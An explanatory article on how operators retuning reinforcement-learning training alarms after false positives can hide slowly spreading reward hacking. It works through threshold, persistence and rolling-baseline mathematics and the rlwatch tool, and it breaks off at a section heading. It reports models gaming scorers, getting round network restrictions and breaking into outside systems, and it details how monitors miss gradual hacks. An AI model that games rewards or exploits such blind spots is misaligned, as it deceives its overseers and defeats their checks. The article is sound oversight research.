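# How retuning training alarms after false positives can hide slow reward hacking

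## What do alarms on a training run watch for, and why are most of them false?

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its outputs and adjusting the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. AI companies use it to turn a language model that only continues text into one that answers questions, writes working code or operates a web browser. A training run produces far more outputs than anyone could read, so engineers have software track a few numbers and set alarms, which are rules that notify an operator when one of those numbers looks abnormal. When an alarm goes off, the cause usually turns out to be harmless, and operators respond by making the alarm harder to set off. It may then also fail to go off while a model gradually learns to cheat.

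### Proxy reward and reward hacking

In a typical round of training, called a step, the software draws a batch of tasks and the model writes several answers to each. A scorer gives every answer a number. An optimiser then slightly changes the model's internal weights to make the answers that scored well more likely and the others less likely. The next step starts from the changed model.

The scorer can be a model that predicts which answers people would prefer, an AI judge, or a program such as a unit test or a maths checker. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) treat all of these as stand-ins for something nobody can measure directly. They write r*(x, y) for how well output y does what the developers want on task x, and r̃(x, y) for the proxy reward, the score that training uses instead. Training optimises only r̃. Early on, a high proxy reward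 usually goes with real quality, but strong optimisation drives the model towards unusual outputs for which proxy reward and quality diverge.

In reward hacking, also known as specification gaming, a model earns high reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing what people intended. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book about failed training runs, gives the example of an agent learning to fill in web forms. The scoring program checks only whether the agent submitted the form. Entering the right values earns nothing extra, so the agent learns to submit forms regardless of what is in them, and the reward curve looks excellent throughout.

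### Six numbers and what moves them

Mean reward is the average score across a batch. An exploit raises it. When Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026) planted faults in training runs in *Towards Robust LLM Post-Training*, the reward curve shifted upward in the reward-hacking runs. But training is meant to raise the reward, and a batch of easy tasks raises it too. Mean reward also fluctuates when nothing is wrong. *Selective-Advantage Entropy-Adaptive Horizon GRPO* (2026) includes a log of an ordinary run on a model with 3 billion parameters, in which mean reward is 6.93, 7.20, 6.78 and 7.04 at steps 30, 60, 90 and 120, while accuracy on test problems stays between 84% and 86%.

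Reward variance is how much the scores differ, usually among several answers to the same task. It rises when only a few answers find an exploit, but also when a batch mixes easy and hard tasks. Verma points out that it drops to zero whenever every answer to a task passes or every answer fails, which can happen just because the task is too easy or too hard for the model. In the 3-billion-parameter run, the standard deviation of the reward was 0.81 at step 5, 0.12 at step 60 and 0.49 at step 120.

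KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far the model has moved from a frozen copy of its starting point. The model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, if p(a) is the current model's probability for token a and q(a) is the frozen copy's, the divergence is the sum of p(a) · log(p(a)/q(a)) over all possible tokens. It is zero when the two agree. Verma treats a sudden spike as a frequent sign of reward hacking or instability. But a model cannot learn without moving, so KL can also rise because training is working. *Closing the Loop* (2026) compares a successful run on grade-school maths problems, where KL rose from 0.013 to 0.084, with a run on harder problems, where it reached only 0.003 because the model had hardly changed. Sudden jumps don't always indicate a fault either. In the 3-billion-parameter run, KL roughly quadrupled between steps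 120 and 150, while test accuracy was 85.4% at both steps. *EP-GRPO* (2026) attributes its occasional spikes to steps where the model met unusual or especially hard reasoning.

Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. When it falls close to zero, the model has stopped exploring and gives nearly the same answer every time, which is why Verma ranks it as the most predictive number on the dashboard. But entropy also falls in healthy runs, and *When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit* (2025) lists a moderate early reduction among the things to expect. A decline doesn't imply cheating either, because *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that entropy fell in models from three different families even when the rewards were random and there was nothing to exploit. *Probe with Participation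 Trophies* (2026) notes that low entropy shows only that a model finds its own continuations predictable, whether or not they are correct.

Gradient norm is the size of the adjustment that the optimiser computes from a batch. It often spikes before a run diverges, but the training method itself can also cause spikes. *EP-GRPO* reports sharp spikes that come from the way its method keeps learning from batches in which all answers score the same, and it does not interpret them as instability.

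The last number is the flag rate, the share of outputs that a separate classifier or a language model acting as judge marks as suspicious. It is the most useful of the six here because it is the only one aimed directly at cheating, but it also changes with the mix of tasks and with inconsistent judging. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that rates of attempted cheating depend so heavily on the training tasks that the company does not compare them across models trained on different ones. Anthropic also found that, on tasks where the model operates a desktop computer, classifiers often could not settle whether an action counted as a reward hack. Inconsistent judgments on such borderline cases make the flag rate fluctuate.

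In a healthy run, nearly everything drifts. Zhang and colleagues describe the normal pattern as reward climbing steadily, entropy gradually falling and KL staying within bounds. They note that when something goes wrong, experts still work out the cause by inspecting curves, logs and sampled outputs by hand. Each false positive, meaning an alarm that investigation finds to be harmless, requires the same work.

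### Why false alarms outnumber real ones

Unusual batches and noisy judges cause false positives, but arithmetic explains why most alarms are false even when the alarm is a good one.

Suppose an alarm checks 10,000 windows of training, each a short stretch of steps, and 100 of them (1%) contain reward hacking. The alarm catches 90% of real problems (its sensitivity), so it goes off in 90 of those 100 windows. It also goes off in 5% of clean windows (its false-positive rate), which is 495 of the remaining 9,900. The operator receives 585 alarms, of which 90, or about 15%, are real.

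In general, if b is the base rate (the share of windows with hacking), s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate, then

share of alarms that are real = b·s / (b·s + (1 − b)·f).

With s held at 90%, the result depends on the other two quantities as follows.

| Windows that contain hacking | Real alarms at a 5% false-positive rate | Real alarms at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67% | 91% |
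| 1% | 15% | 48% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 8% |

Improving the sensitivity hardly helps. An alarm that caught all 100 hacking windows in the example would still be right only 17% of the time. Cutting the false-positive rate from 5% to 1% triples the share of real alarms, so an operator would understandably try that first. But the table assumes that sensitivity stays at 90% while the false-positive rate falls. With a given detector, operators usually reduce false positives by requiring stronger evidence, which also makes the detector miss some real hacking. An operator needs to know how many real detections would be lost and of which kind, and the table doesn't show this.

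Monitoring several metrics at once increases the chance of a false alarm. If each of six alarms had a 5% false-positive rate and they went off independently, at least one would go off in about 26% of clean windows. Training metrics tend to move together, so the actual rate would probably be lower, though still well above 5%.

The sensitivity and false-positive rate used here are about right for a good judge. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested language models as monitors on finished transcripts of agents at work, which people had reviewed. The best monitors caught 80% to 90% of true cases at a 5% false-positive rate. In many of the transcripts METR had told the model to misbehave, and it cautions that such examples are often obvious. Sensitivity varied more in a newer test, *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026). With thresholds set at a 2% false-positive rate, one monitor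 that could not see the models' reasoning caught 86% of one model's hacks on a coding benchmark and 61% of the hacks by a second group of models. The paper attributes the gap mostly to which tasks each model hacked on, so a sensitivity measured on one set of tasks may not hold for another. At a 1% base rate, 30% of alarms would be real with the higher sensitivity and 24% with the lower.

The base rate is harder to pin down. METR went looking for bad behaviour and says that the frequencies in its data are not base rates. The closest measurements come from AI companies' reviews of their own training. Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from the training of Claude Mythos Preview. In about 0.01% of episodes (an episode is one attempt at one task), the model got round network restrictions to download data that would shortcut the task, and it tried to in about 0.05%. For the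 later training of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic estimated that cheating earned reward in about 0.06% of episodes on a large family of coding tasks, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models. On a different set of tasks, its judge flagged attempts to cheat in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes. Many of those attempts were no doubt real, so the flags are not strictly false positives. Still, an operator looking for cheating that earned reward would have to go through dozens or hundreds of flags to find each case.

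These percentages count episodes, while the worked example counts windows. If a window held 10,000 episodes and 0.06% of them were rewarded cheats, every window would contain about six, and an alarm that went off at any hacking at all would never stop. The 1% in the example therefore has to mean windows in which hacking has risen far enough above its usual level to need action. The episode counts do not measure that, so the 1% is only illustrative. Most alarms would still be false if the true figure were a few times higher, because with the example's 90% and 5%, more than about one window in twenty would need to have hacking at that level before most alarms were real.

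When the target is very rare, false alarms can vastly outnumber real ones. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts after Claude models broke into outside companies' systems during security tests. A first filter for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them. A second review, by Claude, found the four incidents that the company already knew about and no others as severe. Anthropic had deliberately made the first filter broad, which was practical because a machine read the 9.2 million transcripts. People answering alarms during a live run can't review that many.

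Published scores can make detectors look more reliable than they are in practice. Zhang and colleagues report that their detector for training faults has an F1 score of 88% on obvious faults and 74% on subtle ones. F1 combines sensitivity with the share of alarms that are real. Their collection contains 768 runs with planted faults and 11 normal runs, whereas faults are the exception in ordinary training. The score is therefore a fair way to compare detectors but a poor guide to how many of an operator's alarms will be false.

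### When growth is slow for the alarm

An alarm compares a value with earlier values, such as those from the previous 50 steps or the first 100 steps of the run. Slow exploitation is reward hacking whose share of the model's outputs grows gradually relative to the time span of that comparison. The same growth can therefore be slow for one alarm and fast for another.

If a hack spreads at a constant pace from none of the outputs to 20% of them over 2,000 steps, its share rises by half a percentage point every 50 steps. With 500 outputs per batch, chance alone will shift the measured share by more than that from one step to the next for most of the run. So for an alarm that looks back only 50 steps, the hack counts as slow exploitation. An alarm that compares every step with the first 100 steps of the run would measure a rise of almost 20 points by the end. If the same hack had spread in 20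 steps, both alarms would have measured a large jump. *Detectors*, the documentation of the open-source monitor rlwatch, lists an alarm for steady drift in mean reward, as a possible sign of slow reward hacking. How often hacking grows this slowly has to be determined by experiment.

Operators who get too many false positives retune the alarm. They raise its threshold, require the abnormal value to persist for longer, or compare the metric with its own recent past so that ordinary drift no longer triggers it. Any of these changes can remove many false positives. Whether they also hide slow exploitation depends on how much of a gradual rise the detector now lets through and how much later it goes off. It also depends on how operators respond to alarms. At the rates in the worked example, they investigate eleven harmless alarms for every two real ones, and they may come to respond slowly, carelessly,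 or not at all. A change that weakens the detector may therefore also be what keeps its operators paying attention.

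## How do operators retune an alarm that keeps going off for nothing?

Besides raising the threshold, requiring the signal to persist for longer, or comparing it with the recent past, an operator can quiet an alarm by ignoring more of the start of the run, limiting how often alerts go out, watching fewer things, or turning the alarm off. Each change discards some of what the alarm could have reported, and some of these losses matter much more than others for detecting slow exploitation.

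The documentation of rlwatch covers most of these options. rlwatch is a small Python library that monitors the metrics of a training run and sends a message by Slack, email or a similar channel when one looks wrong. It works with PPO and GRPO, two widely used reinforcement-learning algorithms for language models, and its first public package release was version 0.3.0. The manual of one young tool shows what an operator can change and what its developer considers sensible, but it isn't evidence of what AI companies do. The little evidence on their practices comes from interviews, surveys and the companies' own reports.

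### What each change discards

The most obvious change is to raise the threshold. rlwatch's *KL divergence explosion* describes an alarm that compares the current KL divergence with the mean and standard deviation of the last 100 steps. It sends a warning when KL is more than 3 standard deviations (3σ) above that mean, and a critical alert above 4.5σ. If naturally bursty KL causes false positives, the documentation suggests raising the warning multiplier to 5. The critical level is always 1.5 times the warning level, so it rises to 7.5σ. A reading of 4.8σ, which previously triggered a critical alert telling the operator to probably stop the run, now triggers no alert at all. The retuned alarm misses such moderate deviations, and slow exploitation may produce nothing larger for a long time.

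Operators can require the abnormal value to persist, which discards short episodes. When the metric is noisy, a long persistence requirement also works much like a stricter threshold, so the alarm can miss a slow change. The entropy alarm in rlwatch, for example, fires only after entropy has stayed below 1.0 for 50 steps in a row. Suppose a metric has settled one noise standard deviation past such a limit. Each reading then has an 84% chance of falling on the wrong side, and a single reading on the right side restarts the count. The chance that 50 given readings all fall on the wrong side is about 1 in 5,600. If the metric has settled two standard deviations past the limit, the chance is 32%.

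The problem is worse for the one alarm that rlwatch provides specifically for slow gaming of the reward. According to rlwatch's *Reward mean drift*, it goes off when mean reward moves in the same direction for 50 consecutive steps and by more than 0.1 in total. A single step in the other direction resets the streak. If the readings scatter independently around a steady rise, the reward has to rise by about three noise standard deviations per step before any given 50 moves are more likely than not to be all upward, which is too fast to count as slow gaming. At a tenth of a standard deviation per step, such a streak will in practice never occur. An operator could smooth the curve first, but on raw, noisy readings the alarm would hardly ever detect slow gaming. Even so, rlwatch's *Playbook*, a guide to responding to alerts, suggests a longer streak or warm-up if the model's outputs look good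 after a drift alert, "to reduce future false positives".

A longer warm-up makes an alarm ignore more of the start of the run. The KL alarm ignores the first 20 steps and the drift alarm the first 50, and according to the documentation, 100 or 200 is reasonable when reward climbs steadily early on. The alarm misses any exploit that the model finds in those steps. A longer warm-up can also distort an alarm's baseline. The variance alarm in rlwatch's *Reward hacking proxy* computes its baseline from the first 20 steps after its warm-up and keeps it for the rest of the run. If an operator extends that warm-up from 50 steps to 200, a hack already spreading around step 200 becomes part of the baseline.

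Cooldowns and caps limit a detector's messages without changing the detector itself. According to rlwatch's *Alerts*, a detector that has sent an alert can't, by default, send another of the same severity for 100 steps, although a critical alert can still follow a warning. The operator loses information about how long a problem lasted, which matters little if someone acts on the first message. The cap of 50 alerts per run is riskier, especially for slow exploitation, which tends to become measurable late. Five alarms that each send a false warning every 100 steps use up the cap by about step 1,000, and the operator then gets no message about an exploit that becomes measurable at step 3,000.

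Switching to a rolling baseline hides gradual change, because the reference moves along with the metric (the next section works out by how much). According to the documentation, a rolling baseline "silently follows slow drift", but the KL alarm still uses one by default. Operators can instead choose a frozen baseline, which locks the reference once the first window of readings is full, but they then get more alarms late in long runs, when a healthy model has moved a long way from where it was. The alarm in rlwatch's *Gradient norm spike* uses a frozen baseline by default, on the grounds that a late false positive is "much milder than missing a real explosion". Even there, the advice for late false positives is to raise the multiplier, and an operator who expects a jump at a planned change of tasks can switch to a rolling baseline to absorb it.

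Narrowing the scope means no longer monitoring whatever causes the false alarms. A team might exclude tasks in which the model operates a desktop computer, because Anthropic found that classifiers often couldn't determine what counted as a hack in them. The team then loses all information about those tasks, so excluding them is a bad choice if the team fears an exploit that a judge finds hard to recognise.

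Disabling the alarm removes all its warnings, including the correct ones. The rlwatch documentation suggests doing this for the drift alarm when reward is supposed to rise throughout the run, for example because the tasks are ordered to keep the score climbing. This is defensible because, according to the documentation, the alarm can't separate hacking from learning. But developers want reward to rise in nearly every run, so an operator tired of the alarm could easily decide that the exception applies.

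### What a threshold can and cannot do

Signal detection theory describes the trade-off behind the first of these changes. Engineers developed it for radar, where an operator had to decide whether a blip was an aircraft or noise. Each reading comes from one of two overlapping distributions, one for noise alone and one for noise plus a signal. Whoever sets the alarm chooses a cut-off, and every reading above it is treated as a signal.

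Let k be the threshold, in noise standard deviations above the baseline mean, and let d be the distance by which hacking has shifted the metric, in the same units. Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal value falls below x. For a single normally distributed reading,

chance of a false alarm = 1 − Φ(k)

chance of catching the shift = 1 − Φ(k − d).

Raising k lowers both. Improving one without worsening the other requires a larger d, meaning a measurement that separates hacking from ordinary training more clearly. For a shift of 2σ, the two formulas give these values.

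| Threshold | One false alarm in about | Chance of catching a 2σ shift on one reading |
|---|---|---|
| 3σ | 740 steps | 15.9% |
| 3.5σ | 4,300 steps | 6.7% |
| 4σ | 31,600 steps | 2.3% |
| 5σ | 3.5 million steps | 0.13% |

The figures in the table are for an operator who knows the baseline mean and σ exactly. Estimating them from 100 steps makes false alarms more frequent, especially at the higher thresholds. The last column is for a single reading. A persistent shift gives the alarm many more chances to fire, so in practice the main drawback of a higher threshold is a delay in detection, which is calculated in a later section.

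In a run of 10,000 steps, an operator would expect 13 or 14 false alarms at 3σ, two or three at 3.5σ and probably none at 4σ. Raising the threshold from 4σ to 5σ would remove almost no more false alarms, and it would make the alarm 17 times less likely to catch the shift on a given reading. On these figures, stopping at 4σ looks better than jumping from 3σ to 5σ.

Raising the threshold looks better if the metric really is bursty, which is the condition in rlwatch's advice. Bursty metrics produce extreme values far more often than a normal distribution does. For example, if the metric follows a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled to the same standard deviation, an alarm at 3σ goes off falsely about once in 144 steps. An alarm at 5σ does so about once in 620, which is still slightly more often than the 3σ alarm on normal data. An operator with such a metric has good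 reason to raise the threshold, but going from 3σ to 5σ still cuts the chance of catching a 2σ shift on one reading from 9.1% to 0.7%.

Averaging is a simple way to get better information. If the noise is independent from step to step, the mean of four readings has half the noise of one, so a 2σ shift equals 4 standard deviations of that mean. Suppose an operator averages every four steps and sets the alarm threshold at 4 standard deviations of the mean. This alarm has a 50% chance of catching the shift in four steps and gives one false alarm in about 126,000 steps. The original alarm, which checks each reading against a 3σ threshold, has the same chance of catching the shift within four steps but gives false alarms about 170 times as often, or one every 740 steps. Averaging helps less when a metric stays high or low for several steps at a time, as real metrics often do.

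The theory also gives a best threshold for a single reading. If b is the base rate, C_F the cost of a false alarm and C_M the cost of a miss, the lowest expected cost comes from

k = d/2 + (1/d) · ln[((1 − b)/b) · (C_F/C_M)].

With a 2σ shift, a base rate of 1%, and misses and false alarms equally bad, the best threshold is 3.3σ, so an operator who started at 2σ would be right to raise it. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold is about 1σ. The operator knows C_F well because it is the time each investigation takes. The number of misses and the harm they do are much harder to estimate, and an operator who treats them as zero will calculate that the best threshold is infinite.

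### Why the changes tend to go one way

Operators find out about every false positive because they investigate it, but a miss triggers no alert. When someone raises a threshold from 3σ to 3.5σ and then to 4σ, the whole team can see false alarms decrease, but not the fall from 15.9% to 2.3% in the table's last column. Each change looks like a success, which makes the next one easier to justify. The ratchet argument is that if feedback comes almost entirely from false alarms, successive changes will mostly make alarms less sensitive, even though no one decided to accept more misses.

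rlwatch's instructions lean the same way. Its pages on the KL, gradient-norm, reward-variance and reward-drift alarms offer thirteen tuning suggestions between them. Nine make the alarm quieter, two are for noisy baselines, and two make it more sensitive. Those two are freezing the KL baseline and shortening the drift alarm's streak to 30 steps. So there is a way back, but an operator needs a reason to take it. The documentation recommends freezing the KL baseline "if you've seen drift go undetected on a real run", or if the operator suspects slow drift. An operator with no inkling of the miss won't do either.

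People who monitor machine-learning systems in everyday use describe similar pressures. Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, interviewed 18 engineers and found that too many false positives led teams to silence alerts, at the risk of missing real drops in performance. One engineer estimated that 90% of alerts needed no immediate action and could remember only one critical alert in years. Another said alert rules were hard to write because "no one knows how to set those predicate values" (the thresholds). When the engineer who chose a threshold leaves, successors have trouble interpreting it, which presumably makes them slow to question it. Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, surveyed 91 practitioners, who also reported trouble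 setting thresholds and alert fatigue.

One of the companies in the interviews had automated the process. To reduce fatigue, it was using a model to filter alerts based on how often engineers had acted on earlier ones of the same type. Such a filter could make its own mistakes permanent, because once it hides a type of alert, engineers can no longer act on that type, and the record that led the filter to hide it can't improve.

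The same interviews contain evidence against the ratchet. Experienced engineers preferred to read and filter the alerts themselves instead of silencing them or reducing how many the system reported. Shankar and colleagues explain that someone who knows a system's usual patterns can learn about its health even from false positives. A team with enough such people might never need to raise a threshold. It is also uncertain how far any of this applies to training. A run lasts weeks rather than years, so a threshold has less time to rise, unless the team reuses its settings between runs.

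The closest evidence from an AI company concerns people's judgments rather than thresholds. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes monitors that flag faulty training environments (tasks and their scoring programs) and people who decide whether each flag is correct. By spring 2026 the company was building environments faster than its systems could vet them. In some cases reviewers dismissed the monitors' flags as false positives, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Dismissing flags too readily has much the same effect as raising the threshold, although nobody has changed a setting. Anthropic does not report how many flags reviewers wrongly dismissed, or whether that number grew with the workload, as the ratchet argument would predict. It also does not provide a history of numerical thresholds, which would be the most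 direct test.

### When does an operator learn about a miss?

If operators discovered misses quickly, they would lower their thresholds again and there would be no ratchet. How quickly they discover a miss depends on the fault. Gradient explosions show up fast. The *Playbook* estimates that an operator has 10 to 50 steps between the spike and a non-finite loss, which is hard to overlook. For this fault, rlwatch defaults to the more sensitive, frozen baseline. A missed KL drift has no such obvious result, and for KL the default is the baseline that follows drift. The documentation gives other reasons for the difference, saying that KL is noisy from step to step and that changing the default would affect existing users. Still, the difference is what we would expect if people protect themselves best against the misses they can see.

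Reward hacking is among the slower problems to discover, because the reward, which operators most want to see rise, does rise. To discover that an alarm missed it, someone has to check whether the highly rewarded outputs were any good. Deployed systems have the same difficulty. One engineer interviewed by Shankar and colleagues received feedback on live predictions at least two weeks late, and sometimes never. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 sources, adds that corrective action can prevent the outcome that would have shown whether the alarm was right.

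Missed problems do eventually lead operators to strengthen their monitoring. Anthropic did not detect its model Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to hack rewards until late in training. Since then, the company has been building tools to monitor what its models learn during reinforcement learning, from a few classifiers at first to an automated review of every environment. This work was substantial, but much of it could only benefit later models.

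Public incidents also lead operators to make alarms more sensitive. After Claude models broke into systems during security tests, Anthropic reported that it was tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning to meet alignment, security and monitoring standards after its models breached the AI company Hugging Face, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI*. So operators can reverse earlier loosening, sometimes by a lot. But incidents are rare, and people fix what they can connect with them, so they may never revisit a threshold that someone raised a year earlier to quiet a KL alarm.

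Researchers get feedback about misses much sooner because they work with hacks they already know about. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) sets its monitors' thresholds to allow 5% false positives on a validation set. Its training environment contains a known loophole, so it can also compare these monitors with one that has the correct answers. *It's Just a Small Weapon* also set the 2% limit first and then counted known hacks. One of its two sets of clean episodes has only 187 episodes, so 2% is about four, and a few odd ones could move the threshold noticeably. An operator on a live run can set a threshold the same way, but needs examples of hacking to check for misses.

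Few descriptions of monitoring tools include that second half. Of the 78 sources in the review by Naveed and colleagues that present a monitoring method or tool, 45 give no formal evaluation and nine evaluate it in live use. Anthropic has tried it for training, and reported in April 2026 that it had run a key component of its training monitor on a set of realistic reward hacks. The component detected about 90% of them often enough that the company would have rated them severe issues had they emerged in training. The hacks it did not reliably detect included some in which the model completed only the graded part of a task, and one in which the model stated a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepted it. A company that repeated such a test after every retuning would see some of the monitor's misses within days. But because the test used ready-made examples, it measures whether the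 monitor recognises a hack, not how common a slowly spreading hack has to become before an alarm goes off.

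## Why can a rolling baseline miss a slow rise of any size?

An alarm with a rolling baseline may not go off however common a slowly spreading hack becomes. Because the baseline moves with the metric, the alarm responds to how fast the metric is rising and hardly at all to how far it has risen. A short calculation, based mainly on the mean and variance of evenly spaced numbers, shows how fast the metric must rise to trigger the alarm. The calculation doesn't come from a published source, but work on forecasting and industrial quality control supports parts of it.

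### The limit for a steady rise

*How to spot outliers* (2026), a paper on anomaly detection, gives the standard formula for a rolling z-score. The software takes the current reading, subtracts the mean of the w readings before it, and divides the difference by their standard deviation. An alarm like the one rlwatch uses for KL goes off when the z-score exceeds 3, with w = 100.

Suppose a metric rises by β per step and its readings scatter independently around that line with standard deviation σ. The readings in the window are between 1 and w steps old, so their average age is (w + 1)/2 steps. Since then the metric has risen by

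expected gap = β(w + 1)/2,

which is 50.5β for a window of 100. Once the whole window dates from after the rise began, the gap stops growing, no matter how long the rise continues. Forecasters know this lag well. Nau (2014), in *Forecasting with moving averages*, gives the same expression and notes that a 5-period average trails a trend by 3 periods and a 19-period average by 10.

The rise also makes the readings in the window differ more from one another, which increases the number that the gap is divided by. The variance of w numbers spaced β apart is β²(w² − 1)/12. Adding the noise gives

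window's standard deviation = √(σ² + β²(w² − 1)/12).

Some software divides by w − 1 instead of w when computing a variance, but for a window of 100 this changes the results by less than 1%. The expected z-score is close to the gap divided by this standard deviation.

When β is large, the noise hardly matters and β cancels out, so the expected z-score approaches √(3(w + 1)/(w − 1)), which is 1.75 for a window of 100. A steady rise spreads its values evenly between a lowest and a highest point, and the top of an evenly spread range is about 1.73 standard deviations above the middle. A steeper rise stretches the range and the standard deviation by the same factor, so a steady rise can't bring the expected z-score near 3, however steep it is.

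Noise can still push single readings over the threshold. The table shows how often this happens with a window of 100, once the window contains only readings taken during the rise.

| Rise per step | Total rise in 1,000 steps | Expected z-score | Readings that trigger a 3σ alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.14% |
| 0.01σ | 10σ | 0.49 | 0.46% |
| 0.025σ | 25σ | 1.02 | 0.77% |
| 0.05σ | 50σ | 1.44 | 0.32% |
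| 0.1σ | 100σ | 1.65 | 0.002% |
| 1σ | 1,000σ | 1.75 | Practically none |

The last column assumes that the window's standard deviation always equals its expected value. It actually fluctuates, which makes alarms somewhat more frequent (about 0.18% instead of 0.14% in the first row and 0.56% instead of 0.46% in the second) but doesn't change the pattern.

The alarm is most likely to go off at a slope of about 0.025σ per step, and even then it does so only about once in 130 steps. On steeper slopes it goes off less often. At 0.1σ per step, the metric climbs by 100 noise standard deviations in 1,000 steps, yet the alarm goes off less often than it would if the metric were flat. This is because a reading must be three rolling standard deviations above the baseline mean to trigger the alarm, and the rise has tripled that standard deviation. According to rlwatch's documentation, the z-score never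 crosses the threshold when KL rises slowly over several hundred steps. That is almost exactly right for steep slopes but slightly too strong for gentle ones, where chance crossings do occur.

### The start of a rise, and exponential growth

The alarm is most likely to fire just after a rise begins, because most of the window still dates from before the rise and the mean and standard deviation have barely changed. But this helps only if the rise is steep. With a window of 100, the expected z-score exceeds 3 only if the slope is more than about 0.25σ per step. At that slope, the expected z-score peaks about 20 steps into the rise.

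A steady rise can also trigger the alarm only briefly. At 0.5σ per step, the expected z-score is above 3 from the 7th step of the rise to the 31st, then drops back below 3 while the metric keeps climbing. However steep the rise, the expected z-score is below 3 again by the 33rd step. An operator who has quieted the alarm by requiring 50 abnormal steps in a row would therefore be very unlikely to get a warning about a steady rise of any slope. Without that requirement, an operator might get one burst of warnings, dismiss it as a false positive, and get no further warnings.

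A hack that training reinforces may grow exponentially at first instead of by a constant amount. Exponential growth is easier to detect because the latest reading lies further above the rest of the window, but the growth has to be very fast. With a window of 100 steps, the expected z-score exceeds 3 only if the metric's rise multiplies roughly fifty-fold within the window, which means doubling in less than about 18 steps. For example, a hack would have to go from 1% of outputs to nearly half in 100 steps. The expected z-score levels off at about 2.2 if the hack's share doubles every 50 steps, and at about 2.0 if it doubles every 100 steps.

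Those values are close enough to 3 that noise can push the metric over the threshold. A rise that doubles every 50 steps would cross it by chance about twice during the roughly 200 steps in which the rise emerges from the noise, compared with an average of 0.3 crossings for a flat metric over the same period. A rolling alarm is therefore likely to warn of such a hack with one or two isolated alerts.

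### A worked example

Suppose a metric rises by 0.01σ per step. The hack described earlier was about this slow. It spread to 20% of outputs over 2,000 steps, so its share grew by 0.01 percentage points per step. With 500 outputs per batch, the sampling noise (σ) in the measured share is about one percentage point when the share is near 5%.

After 1,000 steps the metric has risen by 10σ. The expected z-score would be about 10 against a baseline frozen before the rise. But the rolling window's mean is only 0.505σ below the current level and its standard deviation is 1.04σ, so the expected z-score against the rolling baseline is about 0.5.

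A reading triggers the alarm only if it is at least 3.12σ above the window's mean. The rise contributes 0.5σ of that, so noise must add the other 2.62σ. This happens on about 0.46% of steps, compared with 0.14% for a flat metric. In 1,000 steps, the operator would get four or five alarms instead of one or two.

These extra alarms look like the false positives that operators learn to ignore. Noise accounts for more than four fifths of the deviation in each alarm, so a value slightly above the threshold is usually followed by ordinary readings. An engineer who compares the flagged batch with one from 50 steps earlier would find only slightly more hacking, half a percentage point more for the spreading hack. The number of alarms is weak evidence of a rise, because a flat metric produces two or more alarms in about 40% of 1,000-step stretches, and the rising metric produces two or fewer in about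 16%.

The usual ways of retuning would remove even this evidence. If the operator raises the threshold to 4σ, the rising metric triggers well under one alarm in 1,000 steps on average. Requiring two abnormal readings in a row would also eliminate nearly all the extra alarms.

Anyone who plotted the whole run would see a rise of 10σ immediately. But they couldn't tell from the plot alone whether it came from reward hacking, because many metrics rise that much in a healthy run.

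### Other ways to build the baseline

The expected z-score stays low because the window's mean follows the metric and the window's standard deviation grows with the slope. Operators can weaken either effect by changing the baseline. For five baseline designs, the table gives the expected z-score in the worked example and the slope that would bring it to 3. Both values again apply once the window contains only rising readings.

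| Baseline | Expected z-score at 0.01σ per step | Slope needed to reach 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Previous 100 steps | 0.5 | No slope is enough |
| Previous 500 steps | 1.4 | No slope is enough |
| Mean of previous 100 steps, fixed standard deviation | 0.5 | 0.06σ per step |
| 100 steps, ending 100 steps before the present | 1.4 | 0.024σ per step |
| Straight line fitted to previous 100 steps | 0 | No slope is enough |

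A longer window makes slow rises more visible but doesn't raise the ceiling, which falls slightly towards 1.73 as the window grows. rlwatch suggests a longer window when a KL curve is too noisy to measure well over 100 steps. This is sensible for measuring noise, but the baseline can still absorb a trend.

Fixing the standard deviation, for instance at its value early in the run, removes the ceiling, so the expected z-score grows in proportion to the slope. The mean still follows the metric, so a window of 100 steps detects only rises faster than about 0.06σ per step. To catch the rise in the worked example, an operator would need both a fixed standard deviation and a window of about 600 steps. This design also assumes that the noise stays constant. If healthy training makes the metric noisier, false alarms will increase.

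Leaving a gap between the window and the present works better. Each step of the gap adds β to the difference and nothing to the standard deviation. With a window of 100, a gap of 37 steps is enough to lift the ceiling above 3, and a gap of about 260 steps would bring the expected z-score in the worked example up to 3. With the longer gap, the operator has to wait about 360 steps for a full baseline, and any healthy drift over that span will also add to the z-score.

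Fitting a trend makes the problem worse. Nau notes that a moving average gives biased forecasts of a series with a trend, and that adding a constant for the trend can correct this. That bias is why the rise still produced a deviation of half a standard deviation from the rolling baseline. A baseline that extends a fitted straight line to the next step predicts a steady ramp correctly, so the expected deviation is zero at any slope and the alarm can detect only a change in slope.

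The fitted slope is more useful than the deviation from the line. Over 100 steps, a fitted line estimates the slope with a standard error of about 0.0035σ per step, so a rise of 0.01σ per step is nearly three standard errors from zero. Even a single window therefore contains evidence of the rise, but the rolling z-score discards most of it. Koning and Does (1997) reached a compatible result in industrial statistics. They started from the most powerful test for linear trends and derived a cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, which adds up small deviations over time. It detected trends better than several alternatives, including charts that compare each observation with the ones before it.

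### What quality control has found about baselines that keep learning

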